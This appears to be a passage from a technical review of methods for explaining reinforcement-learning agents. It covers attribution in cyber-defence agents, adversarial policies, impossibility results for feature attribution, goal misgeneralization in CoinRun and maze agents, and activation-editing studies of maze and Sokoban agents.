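Researchers still draw this sort of inference. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) presents a defender for networks that connect vehicles with each other and with roadside equipment. The paper applies SHAP and two other attribution methods to 80 test cases to check that the defender's choices rest on "real threat reasoning" and not on accidental correlations. The features are the defender's estimates of what the attacker is doing, such as probing or attacking. During a confirmed attack, SHAP gives the largest positive score to the belief that an attack is under way.

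This shows that the estimate affects the output, but not whether the estimate comes from real signs of an attack or from something that happened to accompany attacks in training. Checking that would require varying the signs separately in the raw observations.

The paper also argues that the defender responds gradually to uncertainty, because the SHAP scores rise smoothly with the strength of each belief. However, the scores are for logits, and a smooth rise in logits can produce a sudden switch between actions. The reported scores run into the tens of thousands, while a difference of 20 between two logits makes one action nearly 500 million times as likely as the other. Plotting the action probabilities against the strength of the belief would show whether the response is gradual.

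Other researchers make explanations part of the agent's training. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing techniques as after-the-fact rationalisations that don't affect which actions an agent may take. Its system uses an explanation score in training and when deciding whether to carry out an action. *DeepXplain* (2026) adjusts the defender's rewards and training objective to align its decisions with the evidence its explanations identify.

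These methods may produce better defenders, and blocking actions that lack a good explanation could be a useful safeguard. But an explanation can be accurate without influencing the agent, and training an agent to agree with its explanations makes their agreement less informative, because the agent may have learned to produce the right scores. Checking that the actions depend on the evidence would still require masking or editing it.

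Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, study agents that learn to attack. They argue that SHAP and similar methods explain isolated decisions and miss how a strategy develops, so they track the agent's value estimates and prediction errors during training. This can reveal, for example, that an attacker has settled too early on a narrow set of actions. Unlike attribution, it doesn't identify which features of an observation led to a particular action.

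### The blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues removed information about an opponent in the simulated game You Shall Not Pass. Two humanoid robots, a runner and a blocker, start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches the finish line, and the blocker wins if it doesn't. The runner observes the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of the blocker's joints.

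The runner was already capable and had trained against many earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues kept its policy fixed and trained a new blocker, the adversary, to beat it, using less than 3% of the training steps the runner had needed. The adversary never stands up. It collapses into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

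To find out why, they replaced the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical starting position. The runner then behaved as if the blocker never left its starting position, although the runner could still detect contact. The blocker's policy did not change.

| Opponent | Runner loses with normal view | Runner loses with frozen view |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
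| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Freezing the runner's view of the adversary almost completely protected the runner. This should not have helped if the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, so the runner must have been losing because of how its policy responded to the adversary's joint positions.

The replacement value matters less here than in most ablations. A frozen opponent is both false information and an unfamiliar input, which might explain some of the runner's extra losses to the normal blocker. But confusion can hardly explain why a runner's win rate rises from 14% to 99%, since the uninteresting side effects of masking hurt an agent much more often than they help it.

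Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any strange opponent would have the same effect. An opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move its joints each won less than 1% of games against the runner with its normal view. So the runner could cope with opponents that behaved nothing like a normal blocker, but it was vulnerable to the particular positions the adversary had learned.

The activity inside the victims' networks supports this. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a network's activity during games against a normal opponent, then used it to calculate the likelihood of the network's activity in other games. The adversary produced the least likely activity, but the activity produced by the random opponent was only slightly more likely. Distance from the training distribution alone therefore doesn't make this runner fail, and a detector of unusual inputs might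 flag both opponents even though only one is dangerous.

The experiment froze all the joints at once, so it doesn't show which ones matter. Freezing one limb at a time would narrow this down. So would copying the adversary's joint positions into the runner's input while a harmless opponent lies on the ground. If the runner fell in the second test, the positions alone would be enough to bring it down.

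Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against the adversary, whose share of wins fell to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary that beat the improved runner. It also lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner. The two adversaries look alike but exploit different weaknesses, so freezing the runner's view should help much less against the second.

### An attribution holds for particular opponents

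Seeing the blocker helps the runner against one opponent and hurts it against another, even though the runner's policy is the same in both cases. The importance of this feature to the runner therefore depends on the opponent.

Averaging over opponents can even hide the effect completely. Freezing the view lowers the runner's chance of winning by 31 percentage points against the normal blocker and raises it by 85 against the adversary. If a share q of its opponents are normal blockers and the rest are adversaries, the average change is

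−31q + 85(1 − q) = 85 − 116q

This is zero when q is about 0.73. A researcher who tested the runner on that mixture would find that freezing its view did not change how often it won, and might conclude that the runner ignored its opponent.

Measuring the change in the runner's actions instead of its wins would avoid this mistake, because changes in opposite directions would not cancel out. But the size of the change would still depend on which opponents the runner met. Training the runner against both kinds of opponent didn't remove the trade-off. That runner resisted the original adversary but lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, up from 48% in the same comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features that are useful against normal opponents but easy for an adversary to manipulate.

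The result also varies between policies trained for the same task. In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling over, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others trained from different random seeds.

Foley and colleagues scored their network defenders against both attackers but ran each defender's ablations only against the attacker it had trained with, so the ablation results apply to that pairing. The scores suggest that changing the attacker could matter a lot. SR scored −12.95 against B-line but −269.64 against Meander, while the Meander defender scored −17.71 against Meander and −24.91 against B-line. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP and H-MARL each lost about six times as many points against an attacker that focused on causing damage.

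Repeating the ablations with the attackers swapped would show whether the defenders still benefit from the same information. SR may have learned to use scans to predict where B-line will go next. Meander scans far more widely, so the same response could send SR to the wrong machines. If so, hiding the scans from SR should improve its score against Meander, just as freezing the runner's view helped the runner against the adversary.

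## What a correct attribution leaves open: goals, memory and inner workings

Suppose an attribution has none of the problems described so far. The replacement values are sensible, the opponents are the ones we care about, and the scores show that a prey turned left because a predator was close on its right. We still don't know how the network computed the turn from the predator's position, what the prey would have done if the predator had been somewhere else, or whether the turn served any goal.

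### Same outputs, same scores

Imagine three prey that all turn away from the nearest predator. One uses a short formula. Another looks up each turn in an enormous table. The third simulates the next ten seconds for every turn it could make and picks the one that leads to the fewest captures. If all three give the same action probabilities for every observation, then their gradients, ablation results, Shapley values and minimal counterfactuals will also be the same, because these methods only run the policy on various inputs and compare the outputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, build this into their definition. For them, an attribution depends on the example, a baseline distribution and the model, and the model is just a mapping from inputs to outputs. (Attention weights and layer-wise relevance propagation do depend on a network's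 inner layers, but neither would show that a network was simulating captures.)

Rachum and colleagues define behaviour entirely by action probabilities, which is enough for many purposes. But the difference between the three designs can matter even to someone who only wants to predict the prey. We can only confirm that policies agree on the observations we have tried, and our guesses about the rest depend on the design. A simulation might cope with a situation that never came up in training, for which a table may have no sensible entry.

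A claim about an agent's goal covers more situations than an attribution does. "The prey turns because the predator is near" describes one dependence, while "the prey wants to survive" also predicts that it would dodge a falling rock, and would run towards a predator if the only exit were behind that predator. A prey that merely turns away from predators would do neither. In a world where predators are the only danger and never block an exit, the two prey could act alike at every step, and a correct attribution would credit the predator in both cases.

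*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* draws on work by Amin and Singh to distinguish two reasons why behaviour doesn't determine a goal. Some goals lead to the same actions everywhere. For example, doubling every reward and penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, so no experiment on an agent's actions could reveal which version it was pursuing. Other goals lead to the same actions only in situations the agent has already met, and an experimenter can tell them apart by creating a new situation. One such pair is escaping predators and reaching the boundary between them, the supposed objective of Mi and colleagues' prey. Few researchers study agents' goals. Among the papers covered by three surveys, Rachum and colleagues count 105 that explain individual actions and three that explain an agent's objectives.

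### Different policies, same scores

Very different policies can also get the same score. Suppose a prey observes only its distance from a predator, and that distance is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 metres. The table gives the probability of fleeing for a prey that bolts when the predator is close and for one that freezes instead.

| Distance | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | 7 m | 9 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
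| Bolting prey | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Freezing prey | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With a single feature, the Shapley value is the probability of fleeing minus its average. At 5 metres, this is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for both prey. Both scores are correct, since each prey is more likely to flee at 5 metres than on average. But moving the predator closer would make the bolting prey more likely to flee and the freezing prey less likely.

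Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any attribution method that has two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. (This is the efficiency axiom under another name.)
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. (Shapley's axiom of the same name is a different condition.)

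SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the small range of changes in question. Finally, the models considered must be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

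Under these assumptions, for any behaviour inside the range and any score, some model has that behaviour and that score. This is possible because the score depends partly on the model's behaviour on distant inputs, which can offset the effect of its behaviour on nearby ones.

Now suppose that someone looks only at the score and tries to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let the specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model and the sensitivity be the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the model that is hardest to recognise. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

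specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it does just as well.

This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, not that training tends to produce them. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but no method did well on images. None of these networks was a reinforcement-learning agent, so it is unclear how often SHAP would mislead someone about a trained prey.

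The background rule guarantees that a feature the policy never uses gets a score of zero. The theorem is consistent with this guarantee, but it means that a feature with a score of zero may still affect the output. The theorem doesn't cover the visited-states rule, but only because that rule isn't linear in this sense and can credit features that the policy ignores.

A better way to learn how a policy responds to a change is to make the change and observe the output. Testing the two prey at 3 and 7 metres would distinguish them immediately. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries work as long as the output cannot change faster than some known rate. Any sizeable change must then extend over a range of inputs, and random queries will eventually land in that range. In their example, about 20,000 queries test whether changing ten features by up to 5% can shift the output by more than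 1%. The test detects such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. Running that many queries on a policy network takes little compute, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so each test has to be limited to a small number of features.

### Moving the coin

Testing a claim about an agent's goal requires a situation in which different goals would lead to different actions. The best-known example uses the platform game CoinRun. Experimenters trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels with monsters and obstacles, where it earned 10 points for touching a coin at the far right and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random places.

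Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated this in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%, because most of the coins were on the way. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it did slightly better than the program because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. They also watched it jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

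An accurate attribution could miss the rule "move right". Suppose the agent moves right with an average probability of 0.95, and with a probability of 0.97 in the frame we want to explain. By completeness, the scores of all the features add up to 0.02. The other 0.95 is part of the baseline, and no feature gets credit for it. The map might correctly highlight a monster when the agent jumps, but it can't highlight the reason for heading right, because the agent heads right whatever is on the screen. By contrast, the Pong agents that tracked the enemy's paddle depended on something visible.

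The agent might also have been looking for the wall beside the training coin, rather than following the rule "move right". The experimenters tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. This rules out a policy of seeking the wall and stopping there, but not one of seeking the wall and continuing until the level ends.

The agent's value estimate, by contrast, was highest just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. Gradient maps of the value estimate highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. These maps were probably right about the value estimate, but anyone who used them to explain the agent's movements would have concluded that it was heading for the wall.

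In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert, using levels with randomly placed coins. When the second policy received the game image, it asked for help 11.4% of the time if a coin was visible and never if there was none. When it received only the agent's internal features, it asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That is plausible, but the second policy may have ignored information about the coin because asking near ledges worked well enough. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same features would be a more direct test.

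Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

### Lines, gems and keys

Attributing an action to an object can also leave open which property of the object mattered. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Attributing its actions entirely to the line would have been correct. When the experimenters then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line first). It had mostly been following colour rather than shape. Scoring whole objects could not have shown this, because the line was always yellow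 during training.

In another maze, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests instead, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. "It turned left because of the key" would be a correct explanation in both cases, but we couldn't tell from it whether the agent treats keys as a means of opening chests or as something worth collecting anyway.

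### When the cause is in an earlier frame

The CoinRun agents had no memory, so each action depended only on the current image. A recurrent agent's action also depends on an internal state h, which the agent carries from one step to the next. A saliency map of the current frame holds h fixed, so anything the agent saw earlier can affect the action through h without appearing on the map. This may have happened with the ball in Greydanus and colleagues' Pong map.

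Suppose a prey's memory is set to 1 whenever it sees a predator and halves at every step when it doesn't. The prey flees as long as its memory is at least 0.25. If it sees a predator at step 1 and nothing afterwards, its memory is 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over the first three steps, so it flees at all three. At step 3 no predator is in view, so a map of that frame has nothing to highlight. To find the cause, the experimenter has to remove the predator from step 1 and rerun the three steps. The memory then stays at 0 and the prey doesn't flee.

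Even this can fail if the prey saw the predator more than once. If the predator was visible at steps 1 and 2, removing it from only one of those frames leaves the memory at step 3 at 0.25 or 0.5, and the prey still flees. Either sighting is enough on its own, as either the predator or the neighbour was for the either-signal prey, so the experimenter has to remove the predator from both frames.

Memory can matter even when the current frame contains all the relevant information. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and can always see the whole board. It can't pull boxes, so a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a recurrent Sokoban agent and identified 59 channels, or layers of its internal grid, that seemed to hold its planned moves. When they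 erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the agent had to recompute it from the current board, and the share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The agent therefore seems to use its memory to continue unfinished calculations as well as to remember what it has seen. This fits an earlier finding that agents of this type solved 4.7% more levels when they received the first image ten times before acting. Because the image was the same each time, a map of the board alone cannot explain why the agents found better actions after the repeats.

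### Redirecting a maze agent from inside

If inputs and outputs don't reveal how a policy works, researchers can change something inside the network and see what the agent does. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using an agent that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

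In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the route. A single goal, whether reaching the cheese or reaching the corner, does not describe this behaviour well.

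Mini and colleagues then examined a layer halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. In 11 of the channels, the activations were high wherever the cheese was. To test whether the rest of the network used these channels to locate the cheese, the researchers replaced their activations with those from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's route mainly through the position of the cheese.

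Next, Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But the edit didn't work for every location, and editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so they conclude that the network must have other ways of tracking it.

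They describe the channels as representing a goal. More cautiously, the channels represent where the cheese is, and the rest of the network responds to that. One of their results supports this reading. They calculated how the layer's activations change when cheese appears in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, often as if the cheese weren't there, but adding it had no effect. This would make sense if the difference only indicates that there is cheese at a certain place, because the network already has that information. If it controlled how strongly the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent want cheese more.

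Unlike moving the cheese, editing activations shows where in the network the information travels and that this information can be altered without changing the maze's layout.

### Changing a plan

The Sokoban work comes closest to distinguishing the prey that uses a formula from the prey that simulates captures. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent had learned a planning procedure that its designers had not built in. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Both were far more accurate than probes that received only the board, so the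 activations contained information about future moves that a simple classifier could not get from the board.

A probe can succeed even if the agent never uses the information it detects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes what accompanies an activation from what happens when someone changes it. To test whether the agent used the information, Bush and colleagues changed the activations. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with patterns from random probes.

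| Successes in 200 levels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns show how easily any disturbance can divert the agent. Their results varied widely from one random probe to another, but the trained probes did much better in most cases, so the agent's moves evidently depend on these internal predictions. By Bush and colleagues' definition, planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The evidence for this is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which the decoded plan starts along a blocked route and then switches to a better one.

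Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read a similar agent's plans from its channels without probes. Editing the channels for box and agent movements made the agent switch to a move they chose in 88.1% of 10,000 cases. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked 99.7% of the time, but this is less informative because those channels come just before the output. They also traced how the network extends a path square by square. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans faded over longer distances. They predicted that strengthening the connections that extend paths would help, and doing so by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level. This is impressive evidence that they understood the mechanism, since training never rewarded the agent for solving a board of that size.

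We can know how an agent plans without knowing what it is planning for. The Sokoban agent's paths run from boxes to targets, but in training every solved puzzle ended with boxes on targets. The agent could have learned the same plans if it had been rewarded for something else that always coincided with boxes being on targets.

### Misleading edits

Edited activations can be off-distribution, just like edited observations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple example in which a network's natural activations, plotted on two axes, always fall within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one natural activation, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, r), gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. They also tested three popular ways of editing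 activations in real networks, and all three produced unnatural activations.

This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But an unnatural activation can switch on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and that pathway may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. The experiment then appears to confirm a false explanation. Mini and colleagues' value of 5.5 carries some of this risk, because they chose it by trying different values on one maze. Their test with activations from other mazes is safer, though it still combines channels that never occurred together, since they come from two mazes. Taufeeque and colleagues recomputed the erased channels from the current board partly to keep the activations close to those in training.

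Researchers now use similar checks on robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes holding an internal feature at a fixed value while the robot moves, to verify that the feature affects the policy's actions.

Even a well-tested mechanism may be only part of the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, warns that finding one pathway doesn't show that it is the only one, and that confirming a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. The maze agent illustrates both points, since it had other ways of tracking the cheese and the edits sometimes didn't change its behaviour. In the Sokoban agent, Taufeeque and colleagues could not work out what 21 of the 96 channels do.
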